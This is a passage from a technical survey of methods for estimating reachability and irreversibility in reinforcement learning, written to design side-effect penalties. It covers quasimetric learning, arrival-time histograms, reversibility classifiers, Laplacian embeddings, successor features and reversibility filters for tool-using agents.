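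The effect of an error on the penalty depends on which state the error concerns. Suppose the storeroom door opens at the first attempt half the time and otherwise jams for good. A robot that welds it shut reduces the storeroom's reachability from 0.495 to 0. With average distances, the storeroom is infinitely far away both before and after, so the penalty is 0. Now suppose the door always opened at the first attempt until the robot damaged it, and now it jams for good half the time. The true loss is again 0.495, but average distances give twice that, 0.99. The shortest recorded trip gives a loss of 0, because the door has opened at least once since the damage.

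The successor distance gives the correct value in every row because it takes the logarithm after averaging. A 50% chance of never arriving adds log 2 to the distance, the same as about 69 extra steps at γ = 0.99. Myers and colleagues report that in a small navigation task with random outcomes, their agent using this distance reached about 80% of its goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%.

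### Whose distances

R is defined for the best policy, but the records come from whatever policy the agent followed. Suppose the robot collected its data by moving one step forwards or backwards at random in a long corridor. With γ = 0.99, E[γ^N] for a spot 10 steps ahead is 0.24 under this policy and 0.90 under one that heads straight there. For a spot 50 steps ahead, the values are 0.0008 and 0.61. A penalty based on the random walk would therefore barely increase if the robot blocked the corridor 50 steps away.

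Plain contrastive learning estimates distances under the policy that collected the data. When Wang and colleagues compared learned values with true values on MountainCar, the contrastive values mostly resembled those of the random policy used to collect the data.

Learned distances can also miss damage if the policy that collected the data behaved badly. If the robot always drove through the vase, the data contains no trip that ends at the far wall with the vase intact, so the penalty doesn't count the loss of that state. Estimating distances for the best policy, rather than the one that collected the data, would avoid this if the data includes the individual steps of the detour around the vase.

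### Current methods

Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD) tries to get from the data-collecting policy's distances to the best policy's, in random worlds as well. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, combine four elements:

1. Contrastive learning supplies distances for the policy that collected the data.
2. A metric residual network enforces the triangle inequality.
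3. A loss term pushes d(s, (s, a)) towards 0, where (s, a) stands for having chosen action a in state s. Choosing an action takes no time, so the distance from s can be no longer than the distance after the best choice.
4. Another loss term pushes e^(−d((s, a), g)) towards γ · E[e^(−d(s′, g))], where s′ is the next state.

Since e^(−d) is reachability, the fourth element is the recursive form of R introduced at the start. It averages reachabilities instead of distances, so rare long trips do not distort it. The third element replaces the explicit search for the best action, but it probably brings back the maximisation bias of UVFAs, because if noise makes the distance after one action too short, the distance from s must be at least as short.

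The paper proves that this procedure converges to the best policy's distances if the data include every action in every state. In theory, the weight should shift from the contrastive part to the other losses during training. The experiments kept the weight constant, so the learned distances are probably a compromise between the two policies.

Myers and colleagues tested TMD on OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots learn from fixed records to reach goals. Some records contain only short trips, which the agent has to join into longer ones, and some mazes have random teleporters. In one teleporter maze with a four-legged robot, TMD succeeded in 50% of attempts, contrastive learning in 20% and QRL in 2%. In another, where the agent was a moving point, TMD reached 29%, but a plainer value-learning method without a quasimetric reached 44%. Myers and colleagues say that they lack a principled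 way to weight the losses against each other, and that other quasimetric networks might represent distances better.

Multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE) addresses the slow spread of information in one-step updates. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, instead pick a waypoint w that the agent reached k steps later and train

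e^(−d((s, a), g)) towards the average of γ^k · e^(−d(w, g))

The number k is random. It is 1 in a fifth of updates (a tenth for camera images), and in the rest it averages about 20 steps, unless the goal comes sooner. Varying k helped in the hardest maze for a simulated humanoid, where MQE succeeded in 26.5% of attempts, compared with 1.7% when k was fixed at 50 and none when it was fixed at 1.

Over 95 OGBench tasks, MQE averaged 36%, against 19% for the next-best method and 13% for TMD. It was the only method to exceed 0.5% in an extra-large maze when trained only on short trips. A real robot arm running MQE put two objects in place in sequence in 10 of 15 trials, and four objects in 2 of 15. The arm never placed four with any of the three other methods. Zheng and colleagues list the hand-made rule for choosing waypoints as the main limitation. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that MQE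 can be sensitive to environments that do not fit the quasimetric assumptions.

MQE has a weaker guarantee than TMD. Its distance includes any detours the data-collecting policy took between s and w. Zheng and colleagues prove only that the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. TMD's guarantee would be more useful for a penalty, though MQE reaches far more goals.

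Two successors from 2026, EikHiQRL and ReQRL, again assume deterministic worlds. QRL limits distances only along recorded steps, whereas EikHiQRL limits how steeply the distance can change around each state, assuming that the robot can move equally fast in every direction. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) replaces this assumption with an estimate from the data. Its method, ReQRL, fits a simple model of where a robot can get within a short time, and infers where the walls are from where the robot has been. For example, a car cannot move directly sideways but can reach a spot beside it by turning and driving, and the model can account for this.

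The table shows success rates for the humanoid in OGBench's giant maze, with records of short trips only.

| Method | Target of the learned distance | Allows for random outcomes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRL | Shortest recorded routes | No | 0.4% |
| TMD | Best policy, in theory | Yes | 6.3% |
| MQE | Better than the data-collecting policy | Yes | 26.5% |
| EikHiQRL | Shortest routes at equal speed in all directions | No | 66% |
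| ReQRL | Shortest routes given estimated motion and walls | No | 79% |

The last two methods also split control between one policy that picks waypoints and another that walks to them, so the distances alone do not explain the jump. GAS, which searches a graph and does not use a quasimetric, scored 83%.

ReQRL would need major changes to protect a vase. In its maze experiments, the distance network receives only the robot's horizontal position. Two states that differ only in the vase therefore give the network the same input, so breaking the vase has a penalty of 0. Adding the vase's condition to the input would conflict with the theory's assumption that all distances are finite, meaning that every goal is reachable from every state. Yamada and colleagues list the simple motion model, the dependence on data with good coverage and the restriction to deterministic worlds as limitations.

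### Success rates and reachability values

All these scores measure how often an agent reaches its goal. None of the papers computes a side-effect penalty, so we can only infer from these scores whether their methods would improve one.

The inference is weak because, as with UVFAs, an agent can choose good actions with inaccurate values. In Wang and colleagues' MountainCar test, ordinary Q-learning with a quasimetric network scored within 0.1 points of QRL on the nine goals, but its values missed fine details that QRL captured. Researchers rarely compare learned distances with true ones, as this test did, but the comparison relied on looking at colour maps and included no average error. *NFTR* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to choose subgoals whether or not the underlying distance is accurate.

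The units of distance can also differ without affecting an agent's choices. ReQRL measures distance in blocks of 12 steps for the four-legged robot and 48 for the humanoid. With γ = 0.99, a place one block away from the humanoid has a reachability of 0.99^48 = 0.62. Putting the raw distance of 1 into γ^d would incorrectly give 0.99.

### False links

The triangle inequality spreads errors as well as knowledge, and mainly in one direction. To enforce it on an arbitrary set of distances, an algorithm replaces each distance with the shortest detour through a third state:

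new d(x, z) = min over y of [d(x, y) + d(y, z)]

Myers and colleagues prove in the TMD paper that this operation never increases a distance. It can correct overestimated distances, but underestimated ones remain and shorten others. Graph search does the same when it connects stored states that the network estimates to be close and looks for the shortest path.

Suppose the graph contains 100 states with the vase whole and 100 with it broken. No route leads from a broken-vase state to a whole-vase state, so 10,000 ordered pairs should be unreachable. If the network wrongly estimates that one of these pairs is a single step apart, every broken-vase state will appear to reach every whole-vase state, because the robot can drive to the start of that false link and onward from its end.

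If each drive takes 10 steps and γ = 0.99, a whole-vase state has a reachability of 0.90 before the vase breaks. Afterwards its true reachability is 0, but the false route of 21 steps gives 0.81. If half of the reference states have a whole vase, the error reduces their contribution to the penalty from 0.45 to 0.05. Without the graph search, the same error would have affected only one pair in 10,000.

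Such a link is hard to avoid. If the network is wrong about one unreachable pair in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the graph will have ten false links on average, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 20,000. Even with one error per million pairs, about one graph in a hundred would contain a false link. Savinov and colleagues could use a percentile to limit the effect of outliers, but a shortest path is a minimum, so it includes false links whenever they give a shorter route.

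Quasimetric networks have a similar weakness without any graph. Let b be the baseline state and s the current one. The triangle inequality gives R(s; y) ≥ R(s; b) · R(b; y), so for every reference state y

R(b; y) − R(s; y) ≤ 1 − R(s; b)

This is reasonable with true values, because an agent that can easily return to the baseline state has lost little. But if the network underestimates the distance from the broken-vase state back to the baseline, that one error limits the whole penalty. If the network estimates five steps, the penalty cannot exceed 0.05, however many reference states the designer uses.

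Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent should investigate when two states appear close but the record contains no short path between them. In a maze, the agent can walk over and find the wall. But to test a false link from a broken vase to a whole one, it has to start from a broken vase.

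## Training the estimator to recognise unreachable states

Suppose the robot has broken the vase, and y is a reference state with the vase whole. Without discounting, y has a reachability of 1 from the baseline state and 0 from the current state, so it contributes 1 to the sum in the penalty. If the network estimates the reachability from the current state as 0.9 instead of 0, y contributes only 0.1. If half of the reference states have a whole vase and the network makes the same mistake on all of them, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and β has to be ten times larger before the robot takes the detour.

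Mistaking an unreachable state for a reachable one harms a goal-reaching agent only if someone gives it an unreachable goal. But a side-effect penalty gets most of its signal from states that have become unreachable, and the usual training data contain few examples of them.

Hindsight relabelling mostly supplies goals that the agent reached. If these goals come from later in the same episode, the network never trains on a state with a broken vase and a goal with a whole one, because the vase stays broken. Taking goals from anywhere in the episode helps a little, since some come from before the vase broke, but these include only the whole-vase states that the agent visited in that episode.

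### Three kinds of target

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied this problem in agents that plan. These agents use a generator, a network that proposes future states as targets, and some of its proposals are unreachable. Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator that estimates whether the agent can get to each target, so that the agent can reject the rest. They distinguish three kinds of target:

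- **Reachable states**, which the agent can get to from its present state.
- **Impossible states**, which do not exist in the environment at all, such as a picture of a grid world with no agent in it.
- **Cut-off states**, which are real but out of reach from the agent's present state.

A penalty depends mainly on cut-off states. Impossible ones matter only if the designer takes reference states from a generative model.

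To test the evaluator, Zhao and colleagues built a grid world in which the agent has to find a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster, while avoiding lava squares that end the episode. The agent cannot drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can no longer reach any state without the sword. The states fall into four classes according to which items the agent holds. These classes have the same structure as those in the earlier world with two vases, where picking up an item corresponds to breaking a vase. For seven of the 16 ordered pairs of classes, the agent cannot get from the first class to the second.

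### A histogram of arrival times

The evaluator outputs a histogram with 16 bins for D, the number of steps until the agent arrives at the target g. For a recorded step from s to s′, the update is

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ matches the target, and infinite if the episode ends in s′ without a match.

Adding 1 moves all the probability one bin to the right, and the last bin covers every distance from 16 steps to never reaching the target. If the target is unreachable, nothing refills the first bins, so after 15 rounds of exact updates all the probability is in the last bin. The UVFA discussed earlier needed 77 rounds at γ = 0.95 to bring its estimate for an unreachable target close to 0.

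A designer could convert the histogram into a reachability estimate by discounting the probability p_t of arriving at step t:

R̂(s; g) = Σ_t γ^t · p_t, for t from 1 to 15

If the histogram assigns a probability of 0.5 to arriving in three steps and the rest to the last bin, the estimate for γ = 0.99 is 0.5 · 0.99³ ≈ 0.485.

The formula's drawback is its short horizon. A state 16 steps away has a true reachability of 0.85, but the formula gives it 0, the same value as an unreachable state, such as one where an irreparably broken vase is whole again. A penalty would need more or wider bins to cover longer distances. The update also follows the agent's current policy instead of searching for the best action. This avoids maximisation bias, but a state can look unreachable only because the agent has not yet learned how to get there.

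### Goals from other episodes and from the generator

The update can only push an estimate towards "never" if the training data include unreachable targets. Zhao and colleagues add them from two sources.

Cross-episode relabelling uses any state that the agent has visited in the same task. Suppose the agent took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. The algorithm can then pair a step when the agent held only the sword with a state in which it held only the shield. No sequence of actions leads from one to the other, so repeated updates move the estimate into the last bin.

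Generator relabelling uses targets that the generator has just proposed. This is the only way impossible states can enter the training data, because no record contains them.

Training on distant and unreachable goals leaves fewer updates for nearby reachable goals, which matter most to a planner. The main experiments therefore took 50% of goals from the same episode, 25% from other episodes and 25% from the generator.

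Zhao and colleagues ran eight sets of experiments with 20 random seeds each. The main set used Skipper, an agent that plans routes through a graph of generated states. Each run trained Skipper on 50 fixed 12-by-12 grids for 1.5 million steps and then tested it on new grids. About 3% of its targets were impossible and 5% were cut off. The table compares Skipper with and without the added evaluator.

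| Target | Goals intended to help | Effect of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Same episode if nearby, other episodes if distant | Lower errors, including for distant states |
| Impossible | Generator | Significantly lower errors, and fewer plans that used such targets |
| Cut off | Other episodes | Significantly lower errors, and fewer plans that used such targets |

Skipper also did better on the new grids. Changing the mixture mostly had the expected effects. More generated goals reduced errors for impossible states, and more goals from other episodes reduced errors for cut-off states. For reachable states, generated goals seemed to make the estimates worse in Skipper but greatly improved them in LEAP, an agent that plans a single chain of subgoals.

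Zhao and colleagues studied planning and did not compute a side-effect penalty in any of their experiments. Their study is still more useful for designing a penalty than most research on goal-reaching, because they compared the estimates with true distances, which they could calculate exactly in small grids. But a planner only has to decide whether to reject a target. In one experiment, the agent ignored a predicted next state if the evaluator gave it less than a 5% chance of being one step away, whereas a penalty needs accurate values on both sides of such a threshold.

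The training data were also unusually favourable because episodes could begin in any state that did not end the game, including ones where the agent already held one or both items. For the robot, this would mean starting many episodes in rooms with a broken vase, which is easy in a simulator but expensive outside one.

Goals from other episodes are not enough on their own. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) already drew their network's goals from a store of visited states, and some of their agents still broke vases. A histogram might have worked better, but nobody has tried one in a penalty.

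### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier to predict which of two observations from the same episode, presented in random order, came first, instead of estimating reachability. If a broken vase always comes after a whole one, the change is probably irreversible, whereas the agent can probably go back and forth between two states that occur in either order equally often.

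Write ψ(x, y) for the probability that y comes after x, given that both occur in the same episode. The reversibility score of action a in state s is the average of ψ(s′, s) over the possible next states s′. It is 0 if the agent never returns to s, and about 0.5 if there is no consistent order. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

score ≥ ½ · (probability of ever returning to s)

where the probability is for the policy that collected the data. A score of 0.02 therefore means that this policy returns at most 4% of the time.

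Failed repairs lower the score, but they have little effect on the estimate from hindsight relabelling. In the earlier example, gluing a broken vase works one time in ten. If the robot breaks the vase and tries to glue it once in every episode, "whole, then broken" occurs ten times for every "broken, then whole". The score is therefore 1/11, or about 0.09, which is close to the true chance of 0.1. Hindsight relabelling gave an estimate of about 0.98 · γ.

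Grinsztajn and colleagues used the classifier either to penalise transitions that look irreversible or to reject actions whose score is below a threshold. They tested both methods on side effects in Turf, a 10-by-10 grid where grass turns brown if the agent steps on it and a stone path offers a safe route. The penalised agent learned to follow the path. With a classifier trained beforehand on random behaviour and a rejection threshold of 0.2, the agent spoiled no grass during training, averaged over ten runs, but learned more slowly.

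In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the penalty helped an agent consistently solve all 1,000 levels. The reachability estimates closely matched the true values, even though few moves were irreversible.

The right threshold varies between environments. In Turf, the best values were between 0.2 and 0.3, and above 0.4 the agent could not reach its goal. In another test, an agent moved at random near a cliff, and at each step there was a 30% chance that wind would push it towards the edge. The agent survived 13 steps on average without the filter, 20 with a threshold of 0.2, 78 with 0.3 and the maximum of 250 with 0.4. Without wind, a threshold of 0.1 was enough.

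The classifier can also judge a step irreversible only because the agent never reverses it. Suppose the robot always drives from its charging dock to the far wall, where the episode ends. It could drive back, but it never does so in the training data, so every step towards the wall looks irreversible. To avoid this, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on the agent's policy changing during training and on some randomness in its actions. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that a nearly deterministic policy can still cause reversible steps to be labelled irreversible and vice versa, and that comparing only observations within a fixed time window misses ways back that take longer than the window.

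Rare reversals cause the same error. If the policy chooses every action with a probability of at least ρ, and an action can be undone in K steps, the guarantee is only

score ≥ ½ · ρ^K

Grinsztajn and colleagues show a Sokoban push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. For an agent that picks among four moves at random, the guaranteed minimum score is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, almost the same as for an irreversible push. The classifier did much better than this bound in practice, but the bound does not guarantee that it will do so in a new environment.

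Even a perfect score would not replace relative reachability. It measures only whether the agent can return to its previous state, so it shares the weakness the simpler measure showed in the box puzzle. It also has no baseline, so a customer eating the sushi would count as an irreversible change. A designer could instead use ψ as a check on another estimator, lowering R̂(s; y) whenever y never follows s. This would work only for pairs of states that occur in the same episode, because ψ is undefined for other pairs.

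### What missing experience can show

All these methods have to treat the agent's failure to reach a state as evidence that the state is unreachable. If the robot has made 30 independent repair attempts and all have failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. These attempts also give no evidence about ways of making the repair that the robot has not tried.

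If the record contained every action in every broken-vase state, and none of them led to a whole vase, repeated updates would bring the estimates for all whole-vase goals to 0. But in a continuous room the record covers only a small part of these states, so the network has to generalise to the others.

The estimator needs the examples that an agent has most reason to avoid producing. Suppose the robot breaks the vase halfway through one episode in 100, so one recorded step in 200 starts with a broken vase. With the 50/25/25 mixture, half of the same-episode goals for these steps have a whole vase, as do nearly all goals from other episodes. Before counting generated goals, about one training pair in 400 then combines a broken vase with a whole-vase goal. If the penalty works and the robot breaks the vase in only one episode in 10,000, the share falls to about one pair in 40,000.

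If the store also discards old experience, the network may gradually forget that broken vases stay broken. The estimated reachability could then rise, and the penalty fall, until the robot breaks another vase. Keeping a permanent set of irreversible transitions would prevent this for known kinds of damage. For other kinds, the estimates may stay high, and an optimising agent could come to favour those side effects.

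### Optimistic and pessimistic defaults

The designer can also choose what to assume about pairs with no evidence. A pessimistic default gives them a reachability of 0, and an optimistic one gives them 1. The table shows the loss under each default for one reference state with a true reachability of 0.9 from the baseline state.

| Situation | Missing evidence | True loss | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
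|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot broke a vase | Route from the current state | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Robot moved a chair it can easily push back | Route from the current state | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Robot broke a vase | Route from the baseline state | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot broke a vase | Both routes | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Neither default is cautious in every case, and both miss the damage when evidence is missing for both the baseline and current states. The earlier cautious combination, which uses a high reachability estimate from the baseline state and a low one from the current state, would detect this damage. But it gives a loss of 1 even when the two states are identical, so it could penalise the robot for doing nothing in an unfamiliar room.

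Experience also corrects the defaults differently. Under a pessimistic default, the robot could learn that moving the chair is harmless by pushing it back, but the penalty discourages it from moving the chair at all. Under an optimistic default, the robot has to break a vase to learn that it stays broken.

Sorstkins and colleagues estimate the probability that the agent returns to its previous state within K steps, and each outcome moves the estimate slightly towards 0 or 1. They compared starting values for this estimate in two small grid worlds. Values of 0 to 0.1 worked best in CliffWalking, where a wrong step sends the agent off a cliff, and values of 0.8 to 0.9 worked best in Taxi, where most moves are easy to undo. The starting value can affect the estimate for a long time, since at the learning rate of 0.01 used in their main experiments, an estimate that starts at 0.1 needs about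 220 successful returns in a row to reach 0.9.

This supports matching the default to how dangerous the environment is, but the evidence is limited. The comparison measured task performance in tabular worlds, and the full method also included a rollback, which returned the agent to its previous state after a bad move. A robot that has broken a vase can't do this. Rollback produced nearly all the improvement. With the reversibility penalty alone, the agent fell off the cliff 2.38 times per episode, compared with 2.21 for ordinary Q-learning.

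### Reversibility ratings for software agents

Some designers of software agents avoid the shortage of examples by listing in advance which actions can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for language-model agents that call tools, such as a function that cancels a booking. A person lists how each tool's effects can be reversed, and the program searches the list for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action. Each sequence is scored from 0 to 1, based on its lowest-scoring step. The filter refuses any call that scores below 0.8 or has no known way to be undone, which is a pessimistic default.

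In simulated customer service, the filter raised the average task reward in eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, while the two strongest models lost more than 0.2 on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues note that task reward does not directly measure how much harm the filter prevents.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort 536 tools into five classes of reversibility and put every unrecognised call in the most irreversible class. People may disagree about these ratings even when they can read a tool's documentation. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving AI suggestions, 75 of the new ratings matched the original list, 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. The paper's experiments also show that undoing an action can itself cause damage. For example, restoring a saved copy of a file erases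 any changes a colleague has made since it was saved.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label tools by their effects and train small language models to ask for confirmation before destructive calls. Models that were not shown the labels learned to associate asking with particular tool names, and asked much less often when given unfamiliar tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

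## Measuring reachability in a learned state embedding

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Computing a penalty involves comparing states, sampling goals and defining rewards, and raw pixels are poorly suited to all three. For example, a passing shadow can change more pixels than breaking a vase does. An embedding replaces the image with a short list, often of one to a hundred numbers. The designer can then use the distance between two lists as the distance δ between states, choose goals whose lists are far apart, or reward the agent for raising one of the numbers.

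UVFAs also contain embeddings, but learn them together with the values of particular goals. Most of the methods below train the embedding before anyone has chosen a goal, so the penalty can only reflect information that the embedding retains.

### Reconstruction and dynamics

An autoencoder compresses the agent's observation s with an encoder φ and reconstructs it with a decoder f. Training minimises the average of ‖f(φ(s)) − s‖², which weights every pixel equally. If the robot covers 300 pixels and the vase covers 20, an encoder that outputs only a few numbers reduces the error more by recording the robot's position than the vase's condition.

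Other methods learn the embedding from transitions between states. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compares several of them. A transition model predicts the next state from the embedding and the action. An inverse model predicts which action led from one state to the next, which should make the embedding represent mainly what the agent controls. The embedding may still leave out the vase, because the robot's change of position is usually enough to identify the action.

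Laplacian representations favour whatever changes slowly. Training looks for an embedding that will

minimise the average of ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² over recorded steps from s to s′

while each number keeps the same spread across states and no two numbers are correlated. Without these conditions, the best solution would map every state to the same point.

An embedding trained with this objective can represent a vase that an autoencoder would ignore. Suppose the vase is broken in half of the recorded states and breaks once every 1,000 steps. A number that is 1 for a whole vase and −1 for a broken one then has an average squared change of 0.004 per step. If the robot moves at random in a corridor of ten squares, the slowest-changing number that describes its position has an average squared change of about 0.1. The vase's condition therefore enters the embedding before the robot's position, provided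 that the vase is visible in the network's input and the record includes it breaking.

### Distances from the graph Laplacian

The embedding is named after the Laplacian of a graph whose nodes are states and whose links are recorded steps. The Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where A marks which states are linked and D counts each state's links. Each number in the embedding comes from one eigenvector v_i of L, and its eigenvalue λ_i measures how much that number changes along the links. The first eigenvector has the same value for every state, so the embedding leaves it out.

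Earlier research assumed that the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two embeddings reflects how easily the agent can get from one state to the other. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this is not true in general. They proposed dividing each number by the square root of its eigenvalue:

φ_i(s) = v_i(s) / √λ_i

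The table shows the effect in a corridor of ten squares, with distances measured from square 1.

| Square | Steps away | Plain distance, two numbers | Rescaled distance, two numbers | Rescaled distance, all nine numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.93 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.94 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.86 | 2.70 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.88 | 2.82 | 3.00 |

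Square 9 looks closer than square 5 by the plain distance, although it is twice as far away. Using more numbers makes this worse. With all nine, the plain distance between any two different squares is √2, because the eigenvectors form an orthogonal matrix, so the distance shows only whether two states are the same. Rescaling gives more weight to the slow-changing numbers, which separate distant parts of the environment.

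When the embedding includes all the numbers, the square of the rescaled distance is proportional to the commute time, which is the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one state to the other and back. Leaving out numbers can only shorten the distance, so an embedding with fewer numbers makes states look easier to reach than they are. The shortest distances shrink the most proportionally. With two numbers, the neighbouring square appears at less than a third of its proper distance.

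Wang and colleagues tested both distances in two grid mazes and two continuous mazes. As an agent approached its goal, the plain distance sometimes increased, while the rescaled distance fell steadily. They also used the distances as an extra reward to guide learning. With the rescaled version, agents reached the same performance in fewer than half as many steps, and embeddings of about ten numbers were enough for mazes with more than 300 states. In these tests the state was only the agent's position, and every move was reversible.

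Commute time is still a poor substitute for R, which depends on the best policy. In the ten-square corridor, the average commute between squares 1 and 5 takes 72 steps, although the direct trip takes four steps each way. With γ = 0.99, using half the commute time as the distance gives a reachability of 0.70 instead of 0.96. If the corridor has 100 squares, the average commute takes 792 steps and the estimate falls to 0.02, although the direct trip still takes four steps each way. Distances in the embedding must therefore be recalibrated for each environment.

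The rescaling needs accurate eigenvalues. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez et al., 2023) later improved the training with an objective that recovers both the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel et al., 2026) uses this objective in ALPS, a planner that groups states by their rescaled distance and searches for a route through the groups. In OGBench's giant maze for the humanoid, with only records of short trips to learn from, ALPS succeeded in 62% of attempts, which is far better than QRL but not as good as ReQRL.

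ALPS does badly with several objects. A robot arm running it moved one cube successfully in 68% of attempts, but with two cubes the success rate was 2%. Shehmar and colleagues think this happens because the embedding represents the whole environment at once. If one cube rests in a different place, the same movement of another cube maps to a distant part of the embedding.

Suppose a room contains ten doors, each of which opens or closes about once every 1,000 steps, independently of the others. The full Laplacian embedding would have a separate number for every combination of doors, such as whether doors 1 and 4 are in the same condition. All 1,023 of these numbers change more slowly than the robot's position in a ten-square corridor, so an embedding limited to 100 numbers would leave out the position entirely, along with most of the combinations. Ten numbers, one for each door, would describe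 the doors completely, but training with this objective does not select for that description.

### A distance without a direction

Distances in these embeddings are symmetric, so they cannot represent that breaking the vase is irreversible. Training has the same limitation, because ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² is the same whether the recorded step goes from s to s′ or from s′ to s.

Suppose the vase stands beside square 5 of the corridor and the robot can knock it over from there. The graph consists of two copies of the corridor, one with a whole vase and one with a broken vase, joined by a single link at square 5. If all links have equal weight, the squared rescaled distance is the number of links between two states. At square 5, the state with a broken vase is therefore one link away from the state with a whole vase, as close as the next square. The true commute time between these two states is infinite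 because the robot cannot undo the break, but the random walk on the graph can cross the link in both directions.

The weights of the links usually depend on how often each step appears in the record. If knocking over the vase is 100 times rarer than an ordinary move, the squared distance between the intact and broken conditions becomes 100. The penalty then rises when the vase breaks, but it would rise in the same way for a cupboard door that the robot opens and closes just as rarely. Rescuing the vase is also penalized like breaking it. In the table, the estimated reachability is γ raised to the squared distance, with γ = 0.99. The target state has the robot where it is now and the vase in its baseline condition.

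| Event | Vase in the baseline state | Vase now | True loss | Estimated loss at squared distance 1 | Estimated loss at squared distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot breaks the vase | Whole | Broken | 1 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Robot steadies a falling vase | Broken | Whole | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

No symmetric distance gives the right answer in both rows, but a quasimetric can.

Shehmar and colleagues found this error in practice. Some OGBench mazes have teleporters that may send the agent to another part of the maze or to a place it can never leave. The embedding put the entrances and exits close together, so ALPS steered the agent toward the teleporters and risked trapping it. In one such maze with a moving point as the agent, ALPS succeeded in 13% of attempts, against 44% for the best other method. In the three mazes with the same kind of agent and record but no teleporters, it succeeded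 in 94% to 98%. Shehmar and colleagues believe they are the first to show that making the graph symmetric can cause problems, since earlier work had reported success in asymmetric environments.

There is no simple repair within this approach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reversible actions. They consider an extension to one-way links difficult, partly because the eigenvalues can then be complex numbers. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, do allow steps that are more likely in one direction than in the other. Their Laplacian averages the agent's actual movements with the same process run backwards in time. For a fixed policy, they prove that the error in values computed from the first k eigenvectors is at most

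‖r‖ · √(1 / (λ₂ · λ_(k+1))) + ‖v‖ · √(2ε / (λ_(k+1) − λ_k))

where r is the reward minus its average, v is the true value function and ε measures how far training falls short of the best solution. The eigenvalue λ₂ is close to 0 if a bottleneck almost cuts the environment in two. Dividing it by 100 makes the first term ten times larger.

A vase that rarely breaks and is rarely replaced creates such a bottleneck. If nobody ever replaces it, the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The vase ends up permanently broken, so states with a whole vase have a long-run probability of 0, and the formula for running the process backwards divides by that probability.

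### Values for many goals from one model

Successor features predict what the agent will encounter and leave the reward until later. The designer supplies a list of features φ(s), and the model learns their expected discounted total under a policy:

ψ(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t · φ(s_(t+1))]

If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s) · w, the policy's value for that reward is ψ(s, a) · w, so one model gives values for every such reward. In practice, the model learns a family of policies, one for each list of weights. Given a new reward, the agent uses the policy whose weights fit it best.

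The features have to suit the goals. Suppose they are the robot's coordinates x and y. The reward for reaching a point in the middle of the floor is high there and 0 elsewhere, and no weighted sum of x and y has that shape. Touati and colleagues found that coordinates did not work for goals in a maze, even though coordinates describe the agent's state completely. But on a ring of n squares, two Laplacian eigenvectors, a sine and a cosine of the agent's position, are enough to produce the best policy for every goal. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) found that performance dropped when they added features irrelevant to the reward or made the existing ones noisy.

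Forward-backward (FB) representations learn the features and the predictions together. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks, F and B, so that

F(s, a, z) · B(g) ≈ M(g | s, a) / ρ(g)

Here z selects a policy, M is the discounted number of future visits to g under that policy, and ρ(g) is how common g is in the record. F represents a state's future, and B represents the ways of reaching a state. To head for g, the agent sets z = B(g) and takes the action with the highest score.

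To turn this score into a reachability, the designer has to divide it by the score for starting at g, as in the successor distance. A penalty would also take more computation than with a UVFA. F takes the policy z as an input, so 100 reference states require 200 evaluations of F at every step, while a UVFA requires only two evaluations of its state network.

FB models perform well by the standards of goal-reaching research. Touati and colleagues compared them with successor features built on ten kinds of embedding, using 13 tasks with simulated mazes and walking robots. FB reached 81% of the score of agents trained separately for each task. Laplacian features came second with 74%, and no other kind did consistently well. In the maze, none of the reconstruction or prediction methods learned good policies. All the environments were deterministic, so the comparison does not cover random outcomes.

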